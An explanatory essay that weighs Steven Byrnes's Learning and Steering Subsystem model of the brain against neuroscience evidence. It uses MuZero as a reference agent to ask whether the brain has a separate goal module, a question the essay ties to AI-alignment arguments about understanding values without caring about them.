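# Does the Brain Have a Goal Module? Judging the Learning and Steering Subsystem Model

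## What it would mean for the brain to have a goal module

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety research, proposed the Learning and Steering Subsystem model to explain where motivation comes from in the brain. He divides the brain into two parts. One part, mostly cortex, striatum and cerebellum, starts life with nothing useful to contribute and gradually learns a model of the world. The other part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains evolved drives such as hunger and sends the signals that train the rest of the brain. If Byrnes is right, the brain seems to keep what a person cares about separate from what they know.

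That possibility matters to an argument about artificial intelligence. Some writers hold that an AI could understand human values perfectly well and still not care about them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this case in *Wouldn’t AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They distinguish understanding a moral precept from being moved by it, and give human examples: ethics lectures have no effect on a serial killer who lacks empathy, and people who study evolutionary biology do not go on to spend their lives donating to sperm banks.

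Critics reply that this way of talking assumes a kind of machine that training does not produce. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) object to a picture that the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had described in other people's work, in which an AI has a "goal slot" and a separate "goal-achieving engine" that immediately pursues any new goal put in the slot. Belrose and Pope think that trained networks have no such slot, and that talk of an AI's goals is a way of categorizing its behavior.

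The two sides do not quite contradict each other. Yudkowsky and Soares need only the claim that a system can understand something without being motivated by it. That can be true of a system with no slot for goals, so it is a much weaker claim than one about architecture. Another essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, grants that a system can know what "honesty" means without being motivated by it, but gives weight to how early in training current AIs pick up such concepts.

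The brain is an obvious test case because it is a learning system that plainly has goals. The way it learns may also resemble the training of artificial neural networks. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's connections to reduce its errors, is closer to learning in a human brain than to evolution. Gradient descent and human learning both act directly on the network that produces behavior, whereas evolution can act only on the genome. They conclude that training is fairly predictable, and they do not discuss goal modules. But if the comparison is sound, it would be useful to know whether the brain's learning network comes with a separate source of goals.

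### An agent that has the parts

Before looking for a goal module in the brain, it helps to have a machine in view whose designers put the parts there on purpose. AlphaZero and MuZero, two game-playing programs from the company DeepMind, are good examples. Both use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a numerical reward. A textbook agent of this kind has four parts:

- a world model, which predicts what would follow from each action;
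- a reward function, which turns events into a reward;
- a value function, which is a learned estimate of how much reward a situation will lead to;
- a policy, which is the rule that picks actions.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) explains how these fit together in MuZero. A first function converts the board, or the recent images from a video game, into a hidden state, which is a large array of numbers. A second function takes a hidden state and a candidate move, and returns the next hidden state and a predicted immediate reward. A third function takes a hidden state and returns a value and a policy, which is a set of probabilities over moves. MuZero can apply the second and third functions repeatedly to follow a line of play several moves deep without making moves on the real board. It runs 800 of these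 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari games, then chooses among moves in proportion to how often the search visited them.

AlphaZero, the earlier program, used the rules its programmers gave it as its world model. MuZero had to learn a substitute for those rules, but it still matched AlphaZero's superhuman play at Go, chess and shogi.

Reward and value are easy to confuse, and it is worth going slowly here. In chess, MuZero receives +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, all at the end of the game. No earlier move earns anything. The value of a position is the reward that the agent can expect from there on:

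v(t) ≈ E[u(t+1) + γu(t+2) + γ²u(t+3) + …]

Here u is the reward at each step, γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over the ways the game might go. Suppose the agent would win 70 games in 100 from some position, draw 20 and lose 10. Ignoring the discount, the value of that position is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, but the reward for reaching it is zero. A queen sacrifice that forces checkmate ten moves later also has a reward of zero, but its value is close to 1.

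Reward and value also have different sources. The rules of the game fix the reward, and practice doesn't change it. MuZero learns to predict reward, but its prediction is separate from the reward itself. Value is entirely learned, so it can be wrong, and it goes out of date if somebody changes the reward.

An agent can improve its value estimates by comparing what it expected with what it got. In the simplest case the error is:

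δ = u(t+1) + γv(t+1) − v(t)

This is the reward prediction error, which is the reward that just arrived plus the discounted value of the new situation, minus the value of the old one. It is positive when things turn out better than expected. According to an essay on Byrnes's work in the magazine Asterisk, the responses of some neurons that signal with the chemical dopamine closely parallel this quantity. A burst of dopamine is therefore not the same as reward, since an animal that fully expects its food may get the food, and the reward, with hardly any burst.

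MuZero's parts are less separate than the list of four suggests. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained all its functions together, only to predict reward, value and policy. The hidden state need not match the true state of the board. It only has to keep what helps with those three predictions, so what counts as winning already shapes MuZero's knowledge of the game. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, Jinke He and colleagues (2023) found that the learned model does poorly at evaluating policies unlike those in its training. MuZero still works because its own policy biases the search toward actions where the model is more accurate. AlphaZero is a cleaner example because the rules of the game are kept outside its network. If even a famous example of an agent with separate parts is somewhat mixed, we should not demand perfect separation from a brain.

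### The parts of the brain

The table below lists most of the relevant anatomy. The last column shows which subsystem Byrnes's scheme assigns each structure to.

| Structure | Where it is and what it does | Side |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex | The folded outer sheet of the brain. Supports perception, language, planning and deliberate movement. Byrnes also counts the hippocampus, which is important for memory, as cortex. | Learning |
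| Insula | An area of cortex hidden in a deep fold at the side of the brain. Handles taste and signals from inside the body. | Learning, as part of the cortex |
| Striatum | A large structure beneath the cortex, from which it takes much of its input. Helps to select actions. Its lower part, the ventral striatum, includes the nucleus accumbens. | Learning |
| Pallidum | Lies next to the striatum and receives much of its output. | Partly Steering |
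| Amygdala | A cluster of cell groups deep in each temporal lobe, best known for its role in learned fear. | Learning: Byrnes groups part of it with the cortex and part with the striatum |
| Cerebellum | Sits at the back of the head, below the cortex. Best known for coordinating movement. | Learning |
| Hypothalamus | A small region at the base of the brain. Regulates hunger, thirst, body temperature and hormones, and takes part in mating and aggression. | Steering |
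| Brainstem | The stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord. Runs breathing and many reflexes. | Steering |
| Dopamine neurons | Cells rather than a region. Those most relevant to reward sit at the top of the brainstem and send fibers to the striatum and cortex. | Steering, going by where the cells sit |

The Learning Subsystem is much larger than the Steering Subsystem. Byrnes (2022), *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, puts the cortex and striatum together at about 80% of the volume of the human brain, the cerebellum at about another 10%, and the Steering Subsystem at less than a tenth. Byrnes groups the amygdala, which some readers may think of as the seat of emotion, with the cortex and cerebellum because he sorts structures by how they come to be useful, regardless of whether they are involved in emotion. Some structures are harder to classify. The thalamus, for example, exchanges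 signals with the cortex and does not wholly fit his definition of a learning structure, but he thinks one of its main jobs is to help run the cortex's learning.

### Byrnes's model and its history

Byrnes divides the brain according to which parts learn from scratch. A part learns from scratch if its outputs are at first no more helpful to the animal than chance, and become helpful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. The genome can still specify the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and the speed at which different areas learn, so Byrnes distinguishes this idea from the blank slate. He claims that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum all learn from scratch, which some neuroscientists and many evolutionary psychologists would reject. He calls these parts the Learning Subsystem and the rest of the brain the Steering Subsystem. The Steering Subsystem runs some reactions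 itself. For example, a circuit in the mouse brainstem detects an approaching bird and connects directly to a circuit for running away. The Steering Subsystem also sends reward and other training signals to the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes uses these signals to explain why a squirrel learns to bury nuts and a person learns to seek status, although their learning machinery is broadly alike.

In terms of the reference agent, the Learning Subsystem supplies the world model, value function and policy, and the Steering Subsystem supplies the reward function.

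In a 2020 blog post, Byrnes divided the brain into neocortex and subcortex, with the amygdala and cerebellum in the subcortex. About a year later he moved both structures to the learning side. He presented the revised model in a series of fifteen blog posts that began in January 2022, and announced the last one in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety series just finished*. The series also exists as a preprint, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, with chapters in place of posts. Byrnes has kept editing the series, most recently with a large round of revisions in January 2026. He does not claim that the two-part idea is original. He credits Jeff Hawkins, who has written books on the neocortex and intelligence, with pushing him toward it, though he rejects Hawkins's talk of an "old brain" and a "new brain".

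The Asterisk essay calls the theory "far from validated in its details" but finds a good deal of neuroscience that fits it. Its author is sympathetic to the theory, having proposed in 2016 that evolution equipped the brain with many specialized training signals. Readers should therefore give the essay's favorable judgment slightly less weight, and perhaps give its reservation slightly more.

### Four tests

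"Goal module" can mean several things, and a brain might have one in one sense and lack it in another. Four questions pull the senses apart:

- Origin: do all of the system's goals start in this part?
- Storage: does this part hold the goals?
- Independent change: can something alter this part so that concerns change and knowledge does not?
- Single objective: does this part specify one thing to pursue?

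MuZero's reward function easily passes the origin test. If the reward were zero for every outcome, training would give the agent no reason to prefer one line of play to another. Byrnes similarly claims that every human motivation, including the desire for justice, comes ultimately from the Steering Subsystem. But "ultimately" is too broad if it covers anything a goal depends on. The brainstem and the heart both keep people alive, so both are causes of every goal anyone has ever had. The test is only meaningful if it requires that differences in the part lead to differences in what the system ends up pursuing, not just that the system stops working when the part does.

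The source of a goal need not be where the goal is stored. A pupil's love of Bach may come from a music teacher, but it is in the pupil. Similarly, MuZero needs no reward to play well once it has been trained. When Schrittwieser and colleagues ran the trained program on Atari games with a single simulation per move, so that it picked moves from the policy alone, it still performed well. After training, whatever directs its play toward winning is in the learned network.

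Someone can accept all of Byrnes's model and still expect the Steering Subsystem to fail the storage test for most adult goals. Byrnes himself expects that if engineers built an AI designed like the brain and wanted it to cure Alzheimer's disease, the concept of curing Alzheimer's would be somewhere in what the AI had learned. Similarly, a person's wish to get out of debt depends on the concept of debt, which nothing in the hypothalamus represents.

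Independent change is the test most directly relevant to the dispute about AI, because it shows whether what a system cares about can change separately from what it knows. The strict form of the test requires a new concern to take effect at once, as in Carlsmith's description of the goal slot, while the loose form allows the system time to relearn.

If an engineer reversed AlphaZero's scoring so that losing earned +1, the program's rules for how pieces move would stay the same, and any search that reached the end of a game would immediately score the result correctly. But in the middle of a game the program relies on its value estimates, which would keep favoring positions that are good for winning until further training changed them. AlphaZero therefore passes the loose form and, for most of the game, fails the strict one. The reversal would disrupt more of MuZero, because its model of the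 game was trained to predict the old rewards. An experiment on an animal has to measure both what the animal wants and what it knows. An injury that leaves a rat indifferent to food shows little if the rat has also forgotten where the food is or what it is.

In chess, MuZero's reward is a single number that tracks a single objective, but one number can also combine several objectives. A reward function could add up points for food, warmth and company into one number, and the agent would still have three things to pursue. The brain may not even have a single number. Byrnes, in his announcement of the finished series, likens a brain-like AI to an agent whose value function has many dimensions, and the Asterisk essay reports his estimate of perhaps hundreds to thousands of separate training signals. Whether the brain has a single objective then depends on how the drives combine. If they trade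 off at stable rates, an observer could treat them as one complicated objective. But hunger, fear and affection might instead each take over in turn, with no common scale between them. A part of the brain that worked like that could be the source of everything a person wants without specifying a single objective.

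## Deciding which parts of the brain learn from scratch

Byrnes assigns brain regions to the Learning Subsystem by one criterion, whether they learn from scratch. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he compares such a region to a new neural network, whose connection strengths are random and whose outputs are useless until training adjusts those strengths. A blank flash drive also learns from scratch in this sense, since nobody can get information out of it before putting some in. For neuroscientists, he uses the hippocampus as a comparison, because the ability to recall memories is valuable but doesn't help an animal that has no memories yet. He describes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum as special kinds of memory in the same sense.

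### What the rule allows

Unlike the blank slate view, Byrnes's rule puts no limit on how much innate structure a learning region can contain. He says the cortex could have 50,000 very different learning algorithms in 50,000 places and still count as learning from scratch, although he doubts that it has so many. Finding innate structure in the cortex would therefore refute him only if that structure did something useful for the animal before any learning took place.

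The rule does not favor nurture over nature either. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can judge whether a song is good but has no instructions for singing one. Trial and error, guided by those judgments, could lead every bird of the species to much the same song. Most people would call that song innate, and they would be right, even though each bird had to learn it. So we can't tell which subsystem a trait sits in just because all humans have it.

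Plasticity needs more care, because the hypothalamus and brainstem clearly change with experience. Byrnes answers that almost any program has quantities that change while it runs. A video game, for example, stores the player's health and inventory without learning anything in the relevant sense. He calls such quantities "idiosyncratic mutable variables". A learning algorithm adjusts hundreds, thousands or millions of numbers, and would probably work better if it were bigger. A tally of past fights is a single number, and it is hard to say what a bigger version would be. Byrnes accepts that there could be a gray area, but says that every real case he has looked at falls clearly on one side.

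### A circuit that changes with experience

In *Experience-dependent plasticity in an innate social behavior is mediated by hypothalamic LTP*, Stagkourakis, Spigolon and colleagues (2020) exposed 138 male mice to an intruder on five consecutive days. Most of the mice attacked sooner and for longer over time. Their aggression leveled off on the fourth and fifth days and stayed high for up to three months, the longest interval tested. About 23% of the mice did not respond to the training.

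The team traced the change to a connection from cells where the amygdala meets the hippocampus to cells in the ventromedial hypothalamus. Earlier experiments had shown that these hypothalamic cells can trigger attacks even in mice with no social experience. The connection was stronger in mice that had become aggressive. When the experimenters used light to strengthen it, the training had more effect, and when they weakened it, the training had less, so the connection seems to help cause the change. The unresponsive mice had lower testosterone, even though the mice are inbred and genetically identical. Extra testosterone restored both the strengthening and the aggression.

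Byrnes can reasonably keep this circuit in the Steering Subsystem, because it could produce an attack before the mouse had ever fought, and winning only strengthened the response. The full effect may involve more than one such adjustment, but a few adjustable connections are still much less than a trained network. Caltech's account of the study, *How aggression leads to more aggression*, reports that changes are expected at multiple sites in the brain. *Familiarity Gates Socially Transmitted Aggression via the Medial Amygdala* describes earlier work in which aggressive encounters and traumatic stress strengthened a different input to the same part of the hypothalamus.

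Another finding in mice is harder for him to explain. According to *Social behaviour shapes hypothalamic neural ensemble representations of conspecific sex*, male and female mice activate clearly different groups of hypothalamic cells in an experienced adult male. In an inexperienced male, the groups overlap, and they gradually separate with social and sexual experience. They did not separate in males that could investigate other mice but not mount or attack them. Thirty minutes of sexual experience with a female was enough to produce the separation and to induce attacks a day later.

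This looks more like learning a category than keeping a tally. Byrnes might answer that thirty minutes is very quick for a general-purpose learner, and that the mouse probably has an innate program that the experience triggers. Or the hypothalamic cells might receive the distinction from an upstream structure that learns it. Both answers are plausible, but the result on its own establishes neither. I would treat "the hypothalamus does not learn from scratch" as a good default with at least one unsettled case.

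### How much of the brain qualifies

Byrnes says that over 90% of the human brain learns from scratch, but his volume figures add up to about 90%, with about 80% for the cortex and striatum and about 10% for the cerebellum. "Over 90%" is correct only if the unrounded figures total more than 90%. The discrepancy is small, and "roughly 90%" is safe to quote. An earlier version of his post gave 96%, but he lowered the figure in July 2024, when he stopped counting the pallidum and thalamus as learning from scratch.

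Little follows from the figure, though. The cerebellum contains about 50 billion tiny neurons called granule cells, more than half of all the neurons in the brain, but Byrnes points out that people can live independently and hold down a job without a cerebellum. A source of goals can also be small. MuZero's entire reward function for chess has only three possible values.

### What newborns can do

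If the cortex, striatum and cerebellum start out useless, some other part of the brain has to control a newborn's behavior. Byrnes cites Morton and Johnson (1991), who thought the evidence pointed toward subcortical control of most of what newborns perceive and do. He also cites Blumberg and Adolph (2023), who argue in *Protracted development of motor cortex constrains rich interpretations of infant cognition* that the cortex does not control a newborn's eyes, face, head or limbs at all.

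Their most detailed evidence comes from rats. Within days of birth, fibers from a rat's motor cortex have reached the spinal neurons that drive its muscles, but the motor cortex does not take on motor functions for at least another three weeks. Until then, its neurons fire after a movement, in response to sensations from the moving limb. Many of these movements are twitches during sleep, which number in the hundreds of thousands a day. By contrast, neurons in the red nucleus, a motor structure in the midbrain, become more active before the forelimb moves in one-week-old rats, and stimulating the red nucleus produces movement.

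Rats are very immature at birth. Kittens are born about as mature as human babies, so they make a better comparison. Before a kitten is 60 days old, electrically stimulating its motor cortex causes movement at only 5% of the sites tested. The figure reaches the adult level of about 67% at around 81 to 90 days. Yet stimulating the superior colliculus, in the roof of the midbrain, already moves the eyes, limbs, neck, whiskers and ears of a two-day-old kitten.

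Nobody can run that experiment on a human infant, but strokes offer some indirect evidence. A stroke in an adult's cortex often causes immediate paralysis. A similar stroke around birth causes no detectable motor disability at first, and the disabling effects of cerebral palsy typically take at least six months to appear. Blumberg and Adolph conclude that the human cortex begins to control movement at about three to six months of age.

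Other developmental scientists disagree, including Liu, Raz and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence for discontinuity between infants and adults*, and Aslin and colleagues, in a separate reply. Critics of Blumberg and Adolph have suggested that cortical influence is weak at birth and strengthens gradually, or that subcortical mechanisms operate first and a parallel cortical system later modulates them. Magnetic stimulation of the motor cortex can make even a preterm baby move, which is some evidence for an early connection. Blumberg and Adolph reply that a working connection does not show that the baby uses it. That is fair, but it leaves their case about humans resting on strokes, brain imaging and comparisons with other species.

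Blumberg and Adolph (2023), in *Infant action and cognition*, say the dispute over movement also bears on "core knowledge", the idea that infants and adults share the same basic representations of things like number and morality. If the cortex cannot move a newborn's eyes, a newborn's gaze is poor evidence of what the cortex represents.

Even if Blumberg and Adolph are right that the cortex cannot move a newborn's body, that only partly supports Byrnes's claim that the cortex learns from scratch. An innate circuit could simply mature late, just as adult teeth come in years after birth without being learned. To favor Byrnes, the evidence has to show that the cortex's later ability to control movement depends on what it took in beforehand. The rat experiments provide some evidence of this, because the motor map that eventually develops lines up with the sensory map that preceded it. Blumberg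 and Adolph think the sensory map lays the foundation for the motor map, which is what one would expect if the cortex were learning from the feedback of the twitches.

Evidence against Byrnes is just as hard to get from infants. He warns that some famous findings may not be real. For example, newborns stick out their tongues when an adult does, but they also do so in response to flashing lights and bursts of music, so they may not be imitating anyone. Even a real ability might be learned. Byrnes says a three-month-old has had 4 million waking seconds of experience, which assumes about twelve waking hours a day and seems high for a baby. He adds that learning could begin in the womb. These cautions are sensible, but they mean that hardly any observation of an infant could count against him unless it came with evidence about which part of the brain was responsible and what that part had already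 learned.

### One algorithm, many copies

Byrnes next points out that the adult cortex handles vision, speech, planning and much else with tissue that looks broadly similar throughout. He believes every area runs roughly the same algorithm. If so, the areas must come to do different things because they receive different inputs and training signals, much as a single type of neural network can learn to produce text, images or music.

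Byrnes does not mean cortical uniformity literally, since areas of the cortex differ. Some have three layers of cells and others six or more, and he cites a 2016 study by Glasser and colleagues that distinguished 180 areas. He treats these as differences in the settings and wiring of one algorithm. As evidence, he notes that three-layered cortex gradually changes into six-layered cortex, which would be strange if the two ran unrelated algorithms.

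I find the claim that the cortex is uniform more convincing than the conclusion Byrnes draws from it. He says he cannot see how the cortex could be uniform without learning from scratch. But two copies of the same network can start training with different connection strengths, and engineers routinely start with a network that somebody else has already trained. Evolution might similarly have given each area of cortex the same learning algorithm and a rough first draft of what that area would need. Byrnes rejects this view, which some people call "evolutionary pretraining", but the cortex's uniformity is not a reason to reject it.

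Some newer evidence for uniformity comes from counting cell types. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) draws on recent atlases of the mouse brain, which sort neurons by the genes they use. The cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum consist largely of the same few cell types repeated many times, with modest local variations, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many specialized types. Chen and Macosko use Byrnes's two subsystems to explain this difference. A learning region gains capacity by adding copies of a standard unit, as an engineer might enlarge a neural network. A steering region needs separate machinery for each of its jobs. Swallowing, for instance, requires dozens of muscles to contract in the right order while the brainstem keeps track of breathing and the contents of the mouth and stomach.

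They express the contrast as a power law:

T = c × Nᵃ

Here N is the number of neurons in a region, T is the number of cell types and c is a constant. The exponent a describes how quickly types accumulate as regions get larger. For illustration, a region with 100 times as many neurons would have 10 times as many types if a were 0.5, and about 250 times as many if a were 1.2. Chen and Macosko say that scaling is "sublinear" (a is below 1) in the learning regions and "superlinear" (a is above 1) in the steering regions, but their text gives no values for either exponent. Values would be useful because an exponent above 1 is a strong claim, which implies that larger steering regions have fewer neurons of each type on average. The result may also depend on where researchers draw the boundaries, since a region that includes many small clusters of cells is likely to contain many types.

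Other studies support the broad pattern that Chen and Macosko describe. Siegel, in *Scientists unveil first complete cellular map of adult mouse brain*, reports that the teams behind the mouse atlas identified over 5,300 cell types. In one of the atlas papers, Zizhen Yao and colleagues (2023) found relatively few neuron types in the upper part of the brain and many more in the lower part. Kimberly Siletti and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than three million cell nuclei from three human donors and also found high diversity in the midbrain and hindbrain. However, Yao and colleagues describe the many types in the lower part of the brain as closely related, which fits less well with Chen and Macosko's description of the types in the brainstem and hypothalamus as highly discrete.

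The interpretation has not yet passed peer review. Chen and Macosko also thank Byrnes for inspiring the subsystem concept, for extensive discussions and for help during the writing. Their paper therefore shows that two specialists in brain cells find his division useful, but not that they reached it independently.

Knowing which cell types a region has also doesn't tell us what it computes. The retina, as Chen and Macosko mention, has dozens of cell types in precise circuits, and its job is to process images. So diverse cell types may suggest that the genome has specified a region's circuits in detail, but they don't show that those circuits contain drives. Chen and Macosko also place the thalamus among the most diverse regions, although Byrnes thinks one of its main jobs is to help the cortex learn. Nor does repeated circuitry show that a region learns from scratch, since a memory chip has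 the same repeated components whether it ships blank or with software already on it.

### Random wiring

Byrnes has one argument that would rule out the first draft if it works. In several parts of the brain, a modest number of incoming fibers fan out to many more small cells, each of which combines a few of the inputs. Neuroscientists call this pattern separation, because two similar patterns of input can activate quite different sets of cells. The granule cells of the cerebellum are the largest example. Byrnes also cites granule cells in the hippocampus and in many areas of the cortex, and the Kenyon cells of the fruit fly.

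He thinks that chance determines which granule cell connects to which nearby fiber. If so, the cells that read the granule cells' output receive a code that is scrambled differently in each animal. The genome cannot specify what a particular granule cell's signal means, because the meaning varies from brain to brain. The reading cells therefore have to learn it, and natural selection could not remove that need while the wiring stayed random.

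Byrnes believes the wiring is random partly because the genome holds less than a gigabyte of information. Storing even one yes-or-no choice for each of 50 billion granule cells would take 50 billion bits, or about 6 gigabytes, so the genome cannot list the connections one by one. But it might not need a list, since a short rule can generate a large and perfectly regular pattern. Better evidence comes from a finding Byrnes cites that genetically identical fruit flies have different connections to their Kenyon cells, which is hard to explain if the genome dictates the wiring.

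Whether this extends beyond the fly may depend on the circuit. In *Scaling Principles of Distributed Circuits*, Srinivasan and Stevens (2019) note that neurons from the retina connect to predictable locations in the visual cortex, whereas the targets in circuits for smell are unpredictable and spread throughout the circuit. This fits Byrnes's argument for smell but is a reason to hesitate before extending it to vision. Byrnes could reply that he means randomness only among immediate neighbors, which is compatible with an orderly map on a larger scale.

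A commenter on Byrnes's post replied that in much of the cortex, neighboring granule cells respond to similar things. A cell that takes input from a random handful of them therefore gets roughly the same signal whichever ones it connects to, and evolution could use this to prepare the cell in advance. The commenter conceded that the argument from random wiring works for the cerebellum and the fruit fly. I think that's about right, and that the argument is much weaker for the cortex, where most of the disagreement lies.

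Byrnes puts more weight on his own experience of working with the assumption. For years he has tried to explain facts about the brain and behavior while assuming that these regions learn from scratch, and he reports that this has gone very well. His experience is some evidence for the assumption, since a false one should have led him into dead ends. But he is judging his own explanations, and the assumption is less restrictive than it looks because he can also appeal to learning in the womb, help from the brainstem and minor exceptions.

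### The case for innate content

Byrnes is unsure how many neuroscientists agree with him, because few of them ask which parts of the brain learn from scratch. He expects support from connectionist researchers, who model the mind with simple neural networks, and names Randall O'Reilly as one who has endorsed the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. He expects most evolutionary psychologists to disagree, including Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. They hold that natural selection built specialized mental mechanisms for problems that our ancestors faced repeatedly, such as detecting cheats.

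Some of this disagreement is about where in the brain the evolved machinery is. Byrnes accepts such machinery in the brainstem and hypothalamus, and he accepts specialized skills in the cortex as long as people learn them. If every child has similar innate drives and grows up among people, every child may well become good at spotting cheats. He disagrees with the evolutionary psychologists only if they claim that the skill would develop in the cortex without the relevant learning. Most evidence that a skill is universal, or that it was useful to our ancestors, does not help answer whether it would.

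Anthony Zador's 2019 paper *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* raises a similar difficulty. Zador argues that the genome encodes most animal behavior, and that animals are born with highly structured wiring that lets them learn quickly. Byrnes complains that Zador never considers that the cortex and brainstem might differ. This is a good objection to examples like a foal walking within hours of birth, since the brainstem and spinal cord might be responsible. It is a weaker objection to the point about quick learning, since innate wiring could help the cortex learn quickly too.

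The same commenter asked why evolution would make every animal learn to detect edges anew, when edges have been part of the visual world for as long as there have been eyes. The commenter added that engineers invented convolutional networks, which look for the same local patterns all over an image, because networks without that built-in bias were slow to learn. Byrnes replied that a convolutional network still starts with random connection strengths and still learns from scratch. He is right. The architecture can provide a head start, and the example gives no reason to think that the initial connections must provide one too.

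The commenter's most direct evidence is that some neurons in the visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle, even in animals that have never seen anything because experimenters kept their eyelids shut. Byrnes asked whether this would still be true without retinal waves, bursts of activity that sweep across the retina before the eyes open. The commenter answered that blocking the waves substantially disrupts the cortex, and that mice with abnormal waves fail to track moving stripes.

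So the cortex may well learn about edges before birth or before the eyes open, using training data that the retina generates. This preserves the rule but makes it less informative. If evolution can arrange for the retina to supply the right data, the cortex can have quite specific content at birth that is innate by any ordinary standard yet learned by Byrnes's. The commenter imagined an extreme case, a learning rule whose first step is to set every connection to its adult value. A cortex with such a rule would formally learn from scratch, but in practice it would be no different from one that was finished at the start.

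I think Byrnes can avoid this result by stating explicitly that what a region learns has to depend on the activity it receives. The commenter's imaginary rule would then not count as learning, because it produces the same connections whatever the input. Learning from retinal waves would still count, because different waves lead to a different cortex.

The requirement also helps answer the commenter's question about when the brain is supposed to be "initialized". Connections form, change and disappear throughout development, so there is no moment when the brain is finished but untrained. Genes begin to mark out the areas of the cortex well before birth, while some of its cells are already active. Byrnes proposed asking whether computer code that did the cortex's job, for the same reasons, would look like an algorithm that learns from scratch. The commenter found it conceivable that such a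 program could end up working much as the brain does, but still doubted that the real cortex starts out that way. We couldn't apply Byrnes's test until we had the code. It seems simpler to ask whether a particular ability would have developed if the neural activity had been different.

### What would refute the rule

To investigate that question, experimenters could choose a behavior that helps a young animal survive and show that it disappears when they silence a particular piece of cortex. They could then raise other animals in which the activity reaching that piece of cortex, including retinal waves, is scrambled from the beginning. If the behavior still appears on schedule and still depends on the same piece of cortex, the cortex did not learn it, and the rule is wrong about that piece. Scrambling the activity is better than blocking it, because neurons deprived of all activity may fail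 to develop for reasons unrelated to learning. Finding neurons tuned to edges would not be enough to show that the rule is wrong, since the rule concerns outputs that help the animal.

The rule could also fail on the steering side, if the hypothalamus or brainstem turned out to store a large amount of detailed content that varied with each animal's experience. The nearest thing to this so far is the cells that come to distinguish male from female mice. They would be a serious problem for the rule if they acquired many such distinctions without help from upstream areas.

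Byrnes says he would not be surprised by minor exceptions, such as a small cluster of cells in one of the learning regions that runs a useful behavior without having learned it. Whether such exceptions matter to the question of a goal module depends on what the cells do. A patch of visual cortex with innate edge detectors would not affect Byrnes's account of motivation. But if a pea-sized patch of cortex made some experience rewarding without any training signal from the hypothalamus or brainstem, then not every goal would start in the Steering Subsystem, even if the rest of the cortex learned from scratch.

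## Placing the amygdala, ventral striatum and insula

Byrnes places the amygdala, ventral striatum and insula in the learning subsystem. Most people would guess that they belong in the steering subsystem with the hypothalamus, since popular accounts link the amygdala to fear, the ventral striatum to pleasure, and the insula to disgust and gut feelings. If some learning region does contain an unlearned source of reward, these three are the obvious candidates because they are the structures best known for their part in emotion.

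To decide whether a region belongs to the Learning or Steering Subsystem, it is useful to ask if its output helps an animal that has had no relevant experience. Involvement in emotion can't settle the question, because a region that predicts pain and a region that makes pain unpleasant will both be active around painful events. Similarly, MuZero's value function and reward function both respond to a won game, but only the reward function makes winning the goal.

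### What the amygdala is made of

In *I'm confused about innate smell neuroanatomy* (2023), Byrnes describes the amygdala as a jumble of unrelated neurons that early anatomists lumped together because they lay side by side. He follows the neuroanatomist Larry Swanson, who uses embryonic development to divide the telencephalon, the large upper part of the brain, into three layers: cortex, striatum and pallidum. Some of the amygdala belongs with the cortex and some with the striatum. The basolateral amygdala resembles cortex, whose main neurons excite other cells by releasing glutamate. The central amygdala resembles striatum, whose main neurons inhibit other cells by releasing GABA. Byrnes thinks the medial amygdala does too.

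This ancestry gives Byrnes a reason to expect learning, because if the cortex and striatum learn from scratch, the parts of the amygdala that came from them probably do too. But related tissue can evolve a new function. Byrnes also admits that he classified the medial amygdala by extrapolating from the basolateral and central parts, which is risky because the amygdala is a mix of different structures.

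### Learned fear

The standard evidence that the amygdala learns comes from fear conditioning. An experimenter plays a tone and then gives a rat a mild shock. After a few repetitions, the rat freezes at the tone alone. The rat's genes could not have encoded the link between that particular tone and the shock, so the rat must have learned it from experience, and the amygdala is central to that learning.

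*Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* (Mannella, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of learning in the amygdala. The basolateral part links a cue to a particular outcome, such as a kind of food. The central part supports a direct link between a cue and a response. Lesion experiments separate the two. Rats learn that a cue predicts food, and the food then loses its appeal. Healthy rats respond less to the cue, but rats without a basolateral amygdala respond as before. Damaging the central amygdala as well eliminates the response.

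Fear conditioning fits Byrnes's view that the basolateral and central amygdala consist of dozens or hundreds of small predictors, each of which learns when one bodily reaction, such as releasing digestive enzymes, will be appropriate. But it shows only that the amygdala learns, not that it starts out useless, since the same structure could produce both a learned fear of a tone and an innate fear.

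In *Neuroscience things that confuse me right now*, Byrnes discusses S.M., a woman reportedly missing her entire amygdala and nothing else. She seems to have kept her positive emotions but largely lost negative ones, along with the ability to understand negative emotions in other people. This puzzles Byrnes because other evidence suggests to him that the amygdala triggers both positive and negative bodily reactions. Her case does little to settle where the amygdala belongs in the model, because someone who had lost her learned predictors of danger might behave much like someone who had lost an innate source of fear.

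### Innate responses to smell

Smell is the hardest sense for Byrnes's model to explain. A mouse that has never met a fox will avoid trimethylthiazoline, or TMT, a chemical associated with fox odor. In the model, an unlearned reaction has to come from the Steering Subsystem, so the smell needs a route from the nose to the hypothalamus or brainstem that bypasses the learning regions. Other senses have such a route. Visual signals go to the superior colliculus as well as the visual cortex, and taste signals go to a cluster of cells in the medulla, at the bottom of the brainstem, as well as to the taste area of the cortex. Byrnes looked for an equivalent route for smell in 2023 and could not find a well-established one.

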